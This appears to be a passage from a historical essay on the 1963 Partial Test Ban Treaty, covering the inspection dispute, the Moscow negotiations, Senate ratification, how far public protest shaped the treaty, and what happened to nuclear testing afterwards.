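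The Soviet Union announced on 31 August that it would resume nuclear testing, and American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion the next day. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without inspectors. Khrushchev formally rejected the proposal six days later, by which time his scientists had exploded two more bombs and Kennedy had ordered underground tests. Kennedy said of the Soviet tests that "they had spit in our eye three times". He had wanted the first American explosion to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the test on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

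By the end of 1962 the two countries had exploded more than 200 bombs. Kennedy approved atmospheric tests reluctantly and worried that newspapers would print photographs of a mushroom cloud over Nevada. But the tests made a later agreement easier. Jacobson and Stein report that both sides were approaching the theoretical limits of weapon design and had less to learn from further atmospheric tests.

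### The inspection dispute

The main offers on inspections of Soviet territory were as follows:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3, from December |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| June and July 1963 | Inspection in principle, number left open | None |

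In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his chief disarmament official, William Foster, to go as low as five on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet negotiators would not discuss any number above three.

The American figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, when analysts expected about 100 a year. After they reduced their estimate to 40, the same rule gave eight. A simplified calculation shows how much the remaining gap mattered. Suppose a government hid five tests among 40 suspicious events in a year, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site. Eight inspections would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one test, and three would have about a one-in-three chance.

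Real inspectors might easily have missed the evidence, though intelligence from satellites or agents could have told them where to look. The odds of catching a smaller explosion were much worse, because there were far more earthquakes to check. Eight visits would have covered less than 5 per cent of the 170 events above magnitude 4. American critics of the treaty were therefore right that a few inspections could not rule out cheating. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who did not claim that they could, argued that the risk of being caught would deter a government from cheating, and that an imperfect ban was less dangerous for the United States than no ban.

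Washington also wanted inspections because they might help open up the Soviet Union's closed society, as Eisenhower hoped. In 1959 he spoke of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country. Khrushchev called this spying, and he had grounds for suspicion. In late 1962 his security police arrested Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had given military secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied on secrecy to hide how far behind it was. Even a Soviet government that did not plan to cheat could therefore have had good reason to keep inspectors out.

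A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made agreement harder. In late October 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean told a Soviet diplomat that the United States had a small number in mind. Around the same time, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, encouraged a Soviet scientist to believe that Washington would reduce its demand if Moscow again accepted the principle of inspections. Khrushchev understood from these conversations that three would be enough and, by his own account, used this to persuade his Council of Ministers to renew the offer. When the Americans then asked for eight to ten, he felt deceived. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

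Automatic seismic stations were a possible way around the dispute. In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed recorders, soon known as "black boxes", on each side's territory. Khrushchev offered three, and the West asked for seven. The scientists thought such stations would leave only a few events for inspectors to check, but the American government did not believe the boxes could reliably distinguish a bomb from an earthquake.

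In a secret history of its work, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) judged that better techniques would have made three inspections in 1965 as effective as seven in 1963. Khrushchev publicly withdrew the Soviet offer of inspections in June 1963 and repeated his refusal when the final talks opened, although the agency's history dates the withdrawal to after the treaty was signed.

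Agreement on the number of inspections might still not have produced a comprehensive ban. In May 1963 the staff of Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 senators in favour of the American proposal, ten short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, called the proposal inconsistent with national security even with seven inspections. A treaty with only three inspections would have had even less chance in the Senate. Wiesner later wondered whether senators would have accepted a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections.

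### Why a partial ban was easier

A ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and under water removed the need for inspectors. Foster told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that the United States could detect all but small atmospheric tests from outside the Soviet Union, and underwater tests were also fairly easy to detect. Some explosions in space would be hard to detect, but stations on Soviet soil would have helped only modestly. Each government could therefore rely on national means of detection, meaning instruments it ran itself outside the other's territory. The treaty would also give a government little reason to risk a small secret test in the air, since it could legally test a small bomb underground.

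The partial ban also allowed both weapons programmes to continue. For the Americans this was a safeguard, because their laboratories would keep their staff and be ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. McNamara also saw an advantage in being able to test underground without worrying about secret Soviet underground tests, since these would be legal. A comprehensive ban would have required the United States to stop its own tests without knowing whether the Soviet Union had stopped too.

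The bargain was less attractive to Moscow. By 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two. Underground tests were more expensive, and Soviet designers had specialised in very large bombs, which are hard to test underground. Many in the Soviet weapons industry argued that a partial ban would favour the Americans. American officials expected it to do less than a comprehensive ban to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

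Senator Albert Gore urged a ban on atmospheric tests in 1958, five years before the treaty. Eisenhower offered one in April 1959, though he still wanted international controls. Dulles had opposed such an offer a few months earlier because he thought the world would blame Washington for abandoning a full ban. Kennedy and Macmillan made their own offer in September 1961, and in August 1962 their governments presented complete drafts of both a partial and a comprehensive treaty.

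The Soviet Union rejected all these offers. It insisted that any partial ban include a halt to underground tests without inspection, which the Americans refused after the experience of 1961. The partial ban became possible when Khrushchev dropped this condition in July 1963. He claimed to have made the same offer before, but Jacobson and Stein did not find it in the negotiating record.

### From Cuba to Moscow

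The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to keep pursuing a test ban, though it left the inspection dispute unsettled. In the letters that ended the crisis, each wrote that he hoped to solve the problem. Khrushchev renewed his offer of inspections within two months. By the spring of 1963 the talks had stalled again, and only one of the three weekly meetings at the formal conference in Geneva dealt with testing.

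Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who had helped to lead SANE, was one of the people who kept the two governments in contact. He had been meeting Khrushchev secretly since 1962, and in the spring of 1963, at Kennedy's request, he assured Khrushchev that the president wanted a treaty. Khrushchev told him the story of the three inspections. After returning to the United States, Cousins wrote to Kennedy on 30 April that giving a speech about peace soon might affect Soviet policy. Kennedy had already decided to make such a speech, but Cousins influenced its timing and some of its wording.

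Macmillan was also pressing for progress. In April he and Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev offering to send senior representatives to Moscow, and on 8 June Khrushchev agreed. Two days later, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise required little immediate change, because neither side was known to have tested there since December, but it was public. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet government let its citizens hear a rebroadcast without jamming any of it.

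Kennedy was still asking for a comprehensive ban, but 34 senators from both parties had sponsored a resolution, introduced by Thomas Dodd, for a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the oceans. Dodd had attacked the administration's comprehensive proposal a few months earlier and had led the investigation of suspected communists in SANE. His support showed that a partial ban could attract senators who distrusted both the Soviet Union and the peace movement. On 2 July, Khrushchev proposed a partial ban in East Berlin.

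The negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, led the American team, and Lord Hailsham, the science minister, led the British. Harriman raised the comprehensive ban first, but Khrushchev would not consider inspections, even with safeguards against spying. He compared the offer to a cat's promise not to eat the mice in the room. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, in case technical questions came up, but the Soviets said all their seismologists were out of town or busy.

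The partial ban took ten days to negotiate, using the Western draft of August 1962 as a basis. Four other issues took up much of the time:

- Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two military alliances. Harriman and Hailsham replied that they could not agree to one without their allies, and the final communiqué merely promised further discussion.
- The American draft allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused, and Kennedy gave way although he knew the Atomic Energy Commission would object.
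- The Americans insisted on a right to withdraw, which they needed for Senate approval. They wanted to name nuclear tests by other countries as a reason, while the Soviet side wished to avoid pointing so openly at China. After two days they agreed on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty".
- The United States did not recognise East Germany and did not want the treaty to imply that it did. The negotiators therefore let countries sign in Washington, London or Moscow, so that no government had to accept a signature from a state it did not recognise.

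Kennedy controlled the American side closely. Only six officials outside the White House could read the cables from Moscow, and all instructions to Harriman went through the president. He feared that a leak would give opponents at home time to organise. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

### The price of the Joint Chiefs' support

Kennedy's main concern at home was the Joint Chiefs. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear weapons only by testing in every environment. If they testified against the treaty, the Senate would probably reject it. On 9 July, just before Harriman left, Kennedy discussed the danger with their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange on Nuclear Test Ban*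 (2007) quotes from a tape of the meeting. Kennedy was willing to let the Chiefs speak freely to Congress later, but he did not want them to meet and adopt a joint position against an atmospheric ban while Harriman was in Moscow, because he thought their position would leak.

By August the treaty was signed and the Chiefs were no longer judging a proposal. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, indicated that he would probably have opposed it if it had not already been signed. On 12 August they supported the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

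1. an aggressive programme of underground tests
2. well-supported weapons laboratories that would continue to improve the designs
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if national security required it
4. better instruments for monitoring nuclear activity abroad

Carl Kaysen, a White House official who had been with Harriman in Moscow, later called this a "high price". The third safeguard alone, which kept ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric tests, cost at least $1.6 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. Only the fourth directly concerned checking Soviet compliance, while the other three committed the government to the kind of weapons development that many test ban supporters had hoped to slow.

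The administration made sure senators noticed that underground testing was continuing. On the day the main hearings opened, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a bomb underground in Nevada. In September, during the Senate debate, it exploded two more in one day, one reportedly of about a megaton. Kennedy also sent the Senate leaders a letter with eight assurances. They covered the Joint Chiefs' safeguards and added, among other things, that the treaty did not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war.

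### The ratification campaign

Kennedy presented the treaty in a television address on 26 July, the day after negotiators initialled it. He called it a first step away from "the shadows of war". He also encouraged the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, a bipartisan group of private citizens, and told its leaders which senators needed to hear from their constituents and which businessmen might persuade them.

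He was concerned because letters to Congress in the first days of August reportedly ran about fifteen to one against the treaty. The mail was a poor measure of public opinion, since opponents had been quicker to write. Louis Harris's poll in July had found 73 per cent in favour of a test ban agreement. But a senator who saw only his own mail could easily have thought that voters were hostile to the treaty, so the Citizens Committee set out to produce letters supporting it.

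Harris put support at about 80 per cent in September, a modest increase. Much of the support was shallow. In the survey cited earlier, so many people had no opinion or had not heard of the treaty that only about half of all respondents can have been in favour. But only 13 per cent were opposed, so a senator who voted for the treaty ran little risk of angering most constituents.

The hearings were mostly about military advantage. Teller told senators that the country needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of nuclear weapons and develop missile defences. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, also opposed the treaty. Harold Brown, who ran research at the Pentagon and had previously directed Teller's former laboratory at Livermore, California, testified in favour of it. So did Norris Bradbury, the head of the laboratory at Los Alamos, who thought vigorous underground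 testing would keep the risks small. A subcommittee on military preparedness warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable" disadvantages, but the Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval by 16 votes to 1.

On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Eleven Democrats and eight Republicans voted against, most of them conservatives from the South and West. Kennedy signed the ratification on 7 October.

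## How much the protests contributed to the treaty

People had been protesting against nuclear tests for nine years when the Senate approved the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, attributes Eisenhower's test ban efforts, the 1958 moratorium and Kennedy's signature in 1963 to public opinion and activism, according to the Wilson Center's summary of one of his talks. Other writers put more weight on the spread of nuclear weapons, contacts between scientists, the Cuban missile crisis or the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. Several of these explanations could be partly right, because one may explain why governments started negotiating, another why they agreed in the summer of 1963, and another why they left out underground tests.

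### What officials said in private

The best evidence for Wittner's view is what American leaders said in private. In May 1954, two months after Castle Bravo, Eisenhower told his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." In 1957 he told Edward Teller and other weapons scientists that the country faced "an extremely difficult world opinion situation" and could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Wittner quotes this in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023), along with a warning from John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, that "the slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses". Dulles spoke of "moral isolation" at a meeting in April 1958, where he said the United States could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies.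 Four months later Eisenhower offered the moratorium.

Both men were talking mainly about opinion abroad, among allies, neutral governments and delegates at the United Nations. Alexander Akalovsky, an American interpreter at the talks, recalls in ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) that the big demonstrations of 1958 were "especially in England, less so in this country". Their remarks were also more about America's image than about health. In 1954 Eisenhower said that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot".

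Eisenhower then took no action for four years. Lewis Strauss and the Pentagon opposed a halt, and the scientists who heard the "cross of atoms" remark offered clean bombs as another way to calm the public. In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing first, and Eisenhower's new science advisers told him that a ban would preserve the American lead. Public opinion had given him a reason to act, but he acted only after his advisers showed him a way that seemed safe.

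Opinion also helped keep the moratorium going. In March 1960 Dulles's successor, Christian Herter, reminded his colleagues that "the international state of mind is one of opposition to nuclear tests". That month Eisenhower agreed to a further one-year pause in small underground tests, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, saying he "could not stand out against some kind of reasonable solution". Kennedy expected a "very adverse" reaction abroad if he resumed testing. In early August 1961 he told the National Security Council that the country should clearly test again fairly soon, "but the UN problem is a serious one".

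### The tests that resumed anyway

The Soviet Union solved that problem for Kennedy by testing first, as Burr and Montford put it, and he ordered underground tests within days. Most Americans had been willing to accept a mutual halt to testing since at least 1955, and the moratorium required no inspectors, signatures or Senate vote. If public pressure could not preserve the moratorium, it is hard to believe that the same pressure alone produced a treaty two years later. Moscow paid even less attention to such pressure, and exploded its 50-megaton bomb despite an appeal from the UN General Assembly.

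Protest may have delayed the American return to atmospheric testing. Wittner (2017) quotes Adrian Fisher, a senior official in Kennedy's disarmament agency, who remembered people picketing the White House and concluded, "And that's the reason we didn't resume atmospheric testing." Protest can explain a delay of only about eight months, because the United States resumed in April 1962. Some of the delay had other causes, since Kennedy had decided before the Soviet tests began to prepare for American tests "not earlier than 1962".

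Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the same public mood as a reason to approve atmospheric tests quickly. In October 1961 he suggested that Kennedy do so while the Soviet series was still under way, because the reaction "might be much more severe" if the United States waited. The plans he sent also limited the total fission yield of the American series to reduce fallout. Public opinion affected the timing and design of the tests but did not prevent them.

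### Did the baby teeth persuade Kennedy?

Many popular accounts credit the treaty to the St. Louis tooth survey. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's web page *St. Louis Baby Tooth* states that Kennedy cited the findings "in the signing" of the treaty. *CNI & the Baby Tooth Survey*, a family history by Friedlander, the son of one of the Committee's scientists, reports that people considered the survey an important factor in Kennedy's and Congress's support for the treaty.

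*Louise Reiss, 1920–2011*, The Week's obituary of the survey's first director, reports that her young son Eric answered the telephone in 1961 and heard, "This is John Kennedy. Can I talk to your mom?" According to the obituary, Kennedy called because of her study in *Science* and later used her results to argue for a treaty.

Kennedy may well have called Louise Reiss, but the story reached print half a century later, apparently from a childhood memory, and no White House record of the call seems to have surfaced. The dates also weaken the story's conclusion. *Science* published the study in late November 1961, so a call that year must have come in its final weeks. Kennedy had by then authorised preparations for atmospheric tests. Whatever Reiss told him did not stop him from announcing the tests on 2 March 1962 and starting them in April, which added to the strontium in children's teeth.

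His television address of 26 July 1963 is better evidence of what he wanted Americans to think about fallout. In *Televised Address on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) presented the treaty as a way to reduce tension, fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, and to strengthen American security. The passage about children with cancer in their bones is part of his case about fallout. He conceded that the number of victims might look small beside natural hazards, but insisted that "it is not a statistical issue". Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov had made the same argument against Teller, and five years earlier the US government had been on Teller's side. Kennedy did not mention teeth or strontium, or cite any study.

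Other evidence suggests that fallout troubled Kennedy personally. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later recalled telling him on a rainy day that rain washes fallout out of the clouds. Kennedy looked out of the window and said nothing for several minutes. This too is a recollection, but Wiesner was in the room, and his account is not about the baby tooth survey.

Mangano reports that Louise Reiss's husband, also called Eric, a physician at Washington University, presented the survey's results to the Senate when he testified for the treaty. The only tooth results by then were for children born before the heaviest fallout. The three governments had already signed the treaty, so his evidence could affect only its ratification. Alvarez and Mangano claim only that the teeth "played a role" in ratification. That role was probably small, since the hearings dealt mostly with military advantage.

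The survey could still have influenced the treaty indirectly, by making tens of thousands of families worry about fallout in milk. But that worry had many other sources, including magazine articles, government milk reports and the Soviet tests, and nobody has found a way to separate the survey's effect from theirs.

### Proliferation, Cuba and the finished test series

Kennedy wanted a test ban before Louise Reiss published anything. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* page reports that once elected, he pledged not to resume tests in the air and to exhaust diplomacy before resuming them underground. One of his main reasons for wanting a ban was the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In 1961 only four countries had tested a bomb. At a news conference in March 1963, he said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and called this "the greatest possible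 danger and hazard".

China worried Kennedy most. Burr and Montford describe officials discussing military action against the Chinese programme and concluding that a test ban with Moscow was a better way to stop or at least isolate it. If China tested anyway, the United States and the Soviet Union might act together. He told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action.

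Concern about proliferation explains why Kennedy wanted a test ban much better than it explains the partial ban he got. His disarmament agency advised him in February 1963 that even a comprehensive ban would not significantly hinder new nuclear powers, though it would improve the chances of other measures. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a comprehensive ban was necessary but not sufficient. A partial ban would do even less, because a country could still develop its first bomb underground. The CIA's Ray Cline had already predicted that China would continue its nuclear program and that Moscow could not dissuade it. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would make any difference but "believed it was worth a try".

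The Cuban missile crisis does more to explain the renewed effort of late 1962. It frightened both leaders, and without it Kennedy would have had less reason to send private messages to Khrushchev through Norman Cousins of SANE. Cousins was a link between the crisis and the protest movement, and Wittner's *Looking Back* treats him as almost a third party to the treaty. Kennedy met him for 80 minutes in March 1963, Cousins talked with Khrushchev for six hours in April, and Khrushchev finally accepted that the dispute over inspections was "an honest misunderstanding". The White House aide Arthur Schlesinger later wrote that the State Department, left to itself, would never have proposed the American University speech. Kennedy gave Cousins one of the original signed copies of the treaty.

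Wittner concedes that Cousins had unusual access to leaders, but argues that his standing in the movement increased his influence. That is likely, though he first went to Moscow because Pope John XXIII had asked him to discuss relations with the Vatican. The episode is good evidence that one well-connected campaigner helped the talks, but much weaker evidence that marches and petitions did. The crisis also did not settle the dispute over inspections.

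The decisive change in 1963 was Khrushchev's decision to accept a ban that still allowed underground testing. Another explanation for the treaty is that both governments had finished large test series by the end of 1962 and had little left to learn from testing in the atmosphere, so they would give up less by agreeing to a ban. But the situation had been similar in November 1958, just after the last tests before the moratorium. Hans Bethe told Herter that month that Washington already had weapons of "every type in every yield", yet four years of talks followed without a treaty.

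### Why the Soviet government signed

Soviet citizens could not form a group like SANE or march on a weapons laboratory. They had as much reason to protest as Americans did, since strontium-90 levels in western Russia roughly matched those in the eastern United States. The few people who could object were scientists whom the government needed.

Sakharov repeatedly objected to Soviet nuclear tests. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, his fallout calculations began in 1957, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, asked him for an article against the American clean bomb. In a memoir extract reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov says he proposed a pause of at least a year in place of a new round of Soviet tests in 1958. Designers would rework their devices so that the military could in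 principle deploy them untested, and computers and partial experiments would replace much of the full-scale testing. Kurchatov took the case to Khrushchev but failed to persuade him. In July 1961 Sakharov was the only person at a Kremlin meeting to object openly to ending the moratorium, and in 1962, when he could not stop a test he considered technically pointless, he put his head on his desk and wept.

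Some accounts nevertheless credit Sakharov with the treaty. sakharov.space, a website about his life, claims that the breakthrough became possible "only after" he convinced Khrushchev to accept a partial ban. *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, by Viktor Adamskii, a physicist at the same weapons laboratory, gives a more modest version. Adamskii describes how he and his colleagues, worried about the medical effects of fallout, tried to persuade Soviet leaders to accept a ban on all tests except underground ones.

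Khrushchev already knew the idea from the American offers and resisted it until July 1963, so a conversation in 1962 cannot have been enough to persuade him. But his own designers could credibly assure him, as the Americans could not, that Soviet weapons work could continue underground, and that probably made the decision easier.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), reviewed by Abrams (2001) in *Physics Today*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues more broadly that networks of scientists across the two blocs could change policy even in a rigid dictatorship. The most important network was Pugwash, a series of private conferences that Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat helped to found in 1957, partly in response to fallout. The conferences gave Soviet scientists a respectable way to hear Western arguments and take them home.

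The clearest effects of such contacts were on the attempt at a comprehensive ban, which failed. The proposal for seismic "black boxes" came out of a Pugwash meeting, but Wiesner's private talk with a Soviet scientist helped cause the misunderstanding over three inspections. Governments also monitored these channels. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that the State Department barred some American scientists from private meetings with Soviet ones, and that the independence of scientists from communist countries was doubtful. Evangelista adds that newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet side than he could in 1999.

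Strategic interest explains more of the treaty than the protests do. In March 1958 State Department analysts concluded that Moscow probably saw a test ban as "a relatively cheap way" of stopping other countries from getting the bomb. A ban would hinder American nuclear cooperation with Western Europe and help Moscow resist Chinese requests for weapons. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb. They also disliked the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a nuclear-armed fleet that NATO allies would run jointly, because it might give West Germans a share in nuclear weapons. The treaty mildly restrained West Germany, whose chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly that nobody had consulted him. But it did not affect the Multilateral Force, and Soviet fear of Germany was too old to explain a change of policy in July 1963.

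The quarrel with China fits the timing better. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that month, attacking Soviet policy in talks between the two communist parties while Harriman negotiated the treaty. In Time's *Cold War* report on the test ban talks, Western diplomats named the split as Khrushchev's main reason. A CIA briefing of 30 July also listed it, along with concern about proliferation and the hope of a calmer Europe, which would let him cut defence spending. At a Polish embassy reception, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would make it possible to "call [Beijing] to account" when China tested its first bomb.

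Most of this evidence consists of what Americans believed or overheard, and Khrushchev himself gave them little of it. When Harriman raised the Chinese nuclear programme, Khrushchev replied that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. He may have wanted to embarrass Beijing more than to disarm it. Besides the non-aggression pact, he wanted a freeze in military spending and a German peace settlement, but the Americans put him off. Mastny (2008) therefore asks in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente.

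Harriman thought Khrushchev hoped to isolate the Chinese as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". If he was right, the Chinese explanation depends on the fallout protests. Refusing to sign could shame China only because people in Asia and Africa, whose support both communist powers sought, cared about fallout. Khrushchev also told Harriman that a ban in three environments met the demands of world opinion. He said he opposed an exception for peaceful explosions because world opinion would not understand it.

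People in Tokyo or Delhi could therefore influence the Soviet government, which would have arrested them for marching in Moscow. But their influence was limited. Soviet leaders had called for a test ban since 1955, and Akalovsky believed that "deep down" they did not want the one they were then proposing. In 1961 Khrushchev had shown that he would accept the world's disapproval when he thought the tests were worth it. By 1963 the tests mattered less to him, and he wanted the world's approval more because he was competing with China for it.

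### Whether, when and what kind

The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes atmospheric tests as the "most visible and strongly opposed" part of the arms race. The treaty's ban on these tests is weaker evidence of the protesters' influence than it seems, because the debris that contaminates milk also lets other countries detect an atmospheric test. A treaty that banned only the tests each side could detect would have looked much the same.

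A treaty based on what could be detected would have banned large underground explosions, which are far easier to tell from earthquakes than small ones. In December 1959 Harold Brown, then an adviser to the American negotiators, suggested banning underground tests above 100 or 150 kilotons along with all atmospheric tests. The 1963 treaty instead allows underground explosions of any size, provided that no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. Concern about contamination explains that rule better than the limits of detection do. The negotiators did not restrict underground tests further because the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing.

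By January 1959, John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed giving up atmospheric tests and continuing underground ones, at least until the two sides had solved the problem of inspections. Dulles told him this was politically impossible because the world expected a full ban. Four years of failed talks lowered that expectation. Many campaigners wanted an end to all testing, but fallout was their most effective argument, and a government could answer it without giving up the tests it valued most.

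Protest probably also affected whether there was a treaty at all. The Soviet proposal of May 1955 was part of a plan for general disarmament, and until early 1959 the United States insisted on linking a test ban to progress on wider disarmament, which was getting nowhere. The outcry after Castle Bravo and Nehru's call for a standstill made an end to testing a separate demand that governments had to answer, and Eisenhower's and Dulles's remarks show that they felt the pressure. Without it, the three powers might never have spent five years negotiating a test ban, and Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had no nearly finished treaty to turn to after the Cuban missile crisis.

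There is much less evidence that protest determined the treaty's date. American support for a mutual ban was about as high in 1957 as in 1963, and the largest demonstrations had come earlier. The missile crisis, the end of the test series and the break with China all happened in the nine months before the Moscow talks. Those events would have given the two leaders reasons to seek an agreement even if fallout had been harmless, but the leaders would then have had little reason to choose one that moved the explosions underground.

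## What happened to testing and protest after 1963

Boyer quotes Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at MIT, who said in 1975 that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". The ecological judgment holds up well, but "disaster" is too harsh, since the Senate would probably have rejected anything stronger in 1963. Still, the treaty left the weapons competition almost untouched.

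### Cleaner milk

Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell by about three-quarters between June 1963 and 1967. Radioactive decay explains little of this, because strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years and only about 9 per cent of it decays in four. Most of the drop came because fallout settled out of the stratosphere and few new explosions added more. The United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, before the treaty was signed. The treaty kept them from starting again, as they had after the moratorium. According to the United Nations' radiation committee, the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000.

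Von Hippel estimates 1.3 to 5.2 million eventual victims from 440 megatons, or about 3,000 to 12,000 per megaton. All the underground tests in history total about 90 megatons. If those bombs had exploded in the air, they would have added roughly 270,000 to 1.1 million victims, provided the linear no-threshold model is right. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi, whose book is introduced on the Wilson Center's *Political Fallout* page, counts the treaty among the first international agreements on a global environmental problem.

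France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Together they exploded about 30 megatons in the air, or 7 per cent of the world total, which slowed the recovery without reversing it. The two signatories with the largest arsenals were awkwardly placed to object. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a release of declassified documents, describes a secret Pentagon programme that collected data from the French tests. In 1972 the State Department warned that this amounted to taking part in a banned explosion, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, let the programme continue. When Washington protested about a Chinese test in 1976, a Chinese diplomat replied that it "had no credentials" to complain.

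Pressure over fallout still had some effect on the French. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and a year later France announced that it would move its tests underground. It continued testing underground until 1996.

### Testing moves underground

The United States carried out about 330 nuclear tests before the treaty and 700 after it. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 before and 490 after. Both countries averaged more tests per year after the treaty than before. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period includes almost three years of moratorium. The explosions became smaller on average after the treaty.

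Underground tests were good enough for developing new weapons. The most important were missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, which let a country add warheads without building more missiles. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, reports that the Pentagon opposed a comprehensive ban under President Johnson partly because it would have hindered this work. Some of the tests were very large. In November 1971 the United States exploded a missile defence warhead beneath Amchitka Island in Alaska. The test, called Cannikin, had a yield of slightly under five megatons, more than 300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. About 38 hours later the ground above it began to sink, leaving a crater a mile and a half wide.

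The National Security Archive goes further than Feld and argues that the treaty furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. This is only partly convincing, because without a treaty the laboratories could have tested in the air as well as underground. But Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs would have made it harder for later presidents to cut the underground programme.

Underground tests sometimes released radioactive debris into the air. On 18 December 1970, a test in Nevada called Baneberry opened a crack 315 feet long, and a cloud of radioactive dust rose to about 8,000 feet. Hundreds of workers had to leave the area, and 86 of them needed decontamination. Canadian instruments then picked up fresh radioactivity. According to a State Department record, the Canadians thought Nevada was the probable source, though their readings did not prove it.

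Baneberry therefore probably broke the treaty's rule against debris crossing borders. The Soviet government complained in January 1971, but only orally. The two sides had an unwritten understanding, described in an American document as a "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". According to the National Security Archive, this understanding mattered more to Washington than to Moscow, because Washington wanted to avoid public criticism of nuclear testing in general. Officials had also learned how fallout reached people, and after a leak in April 1966 sent a radioactive cloud towards the Midwest, a herd of dairy cows in Nevada was temporarily switched to stored feed. The Atomic Energy Commission later concluded that the leak had posed no health risk.

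These leaks were tiny compared with the fallout of 1962 and probably caused little illness. But the silence about them deprived campaigners of evidence that underground testing had not entirely solved the problem.

### A first step?

Supporters of the treaty have defended it as a first step in arms control. Washington and Moscow had already agreed in June 1963 to set up the hotline, an emergency communications link. In 1967 they and other states banned nuclear weapons from orbit. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which followed in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1971 the two powers agreed to improve the hotline and to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in 1972 they set their first limits on missile launchers and missile defences.

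The same improvement in relations could have produced both the 1963 treaty and these later agreements, so the treaty did not necessarily cause them. The best evidence for a link is the preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which cites the 1963 promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests. Kennedy had feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but in 2026 there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies probably did more to limit that number than the 1963 ban, which let new nuclear powers test underground.

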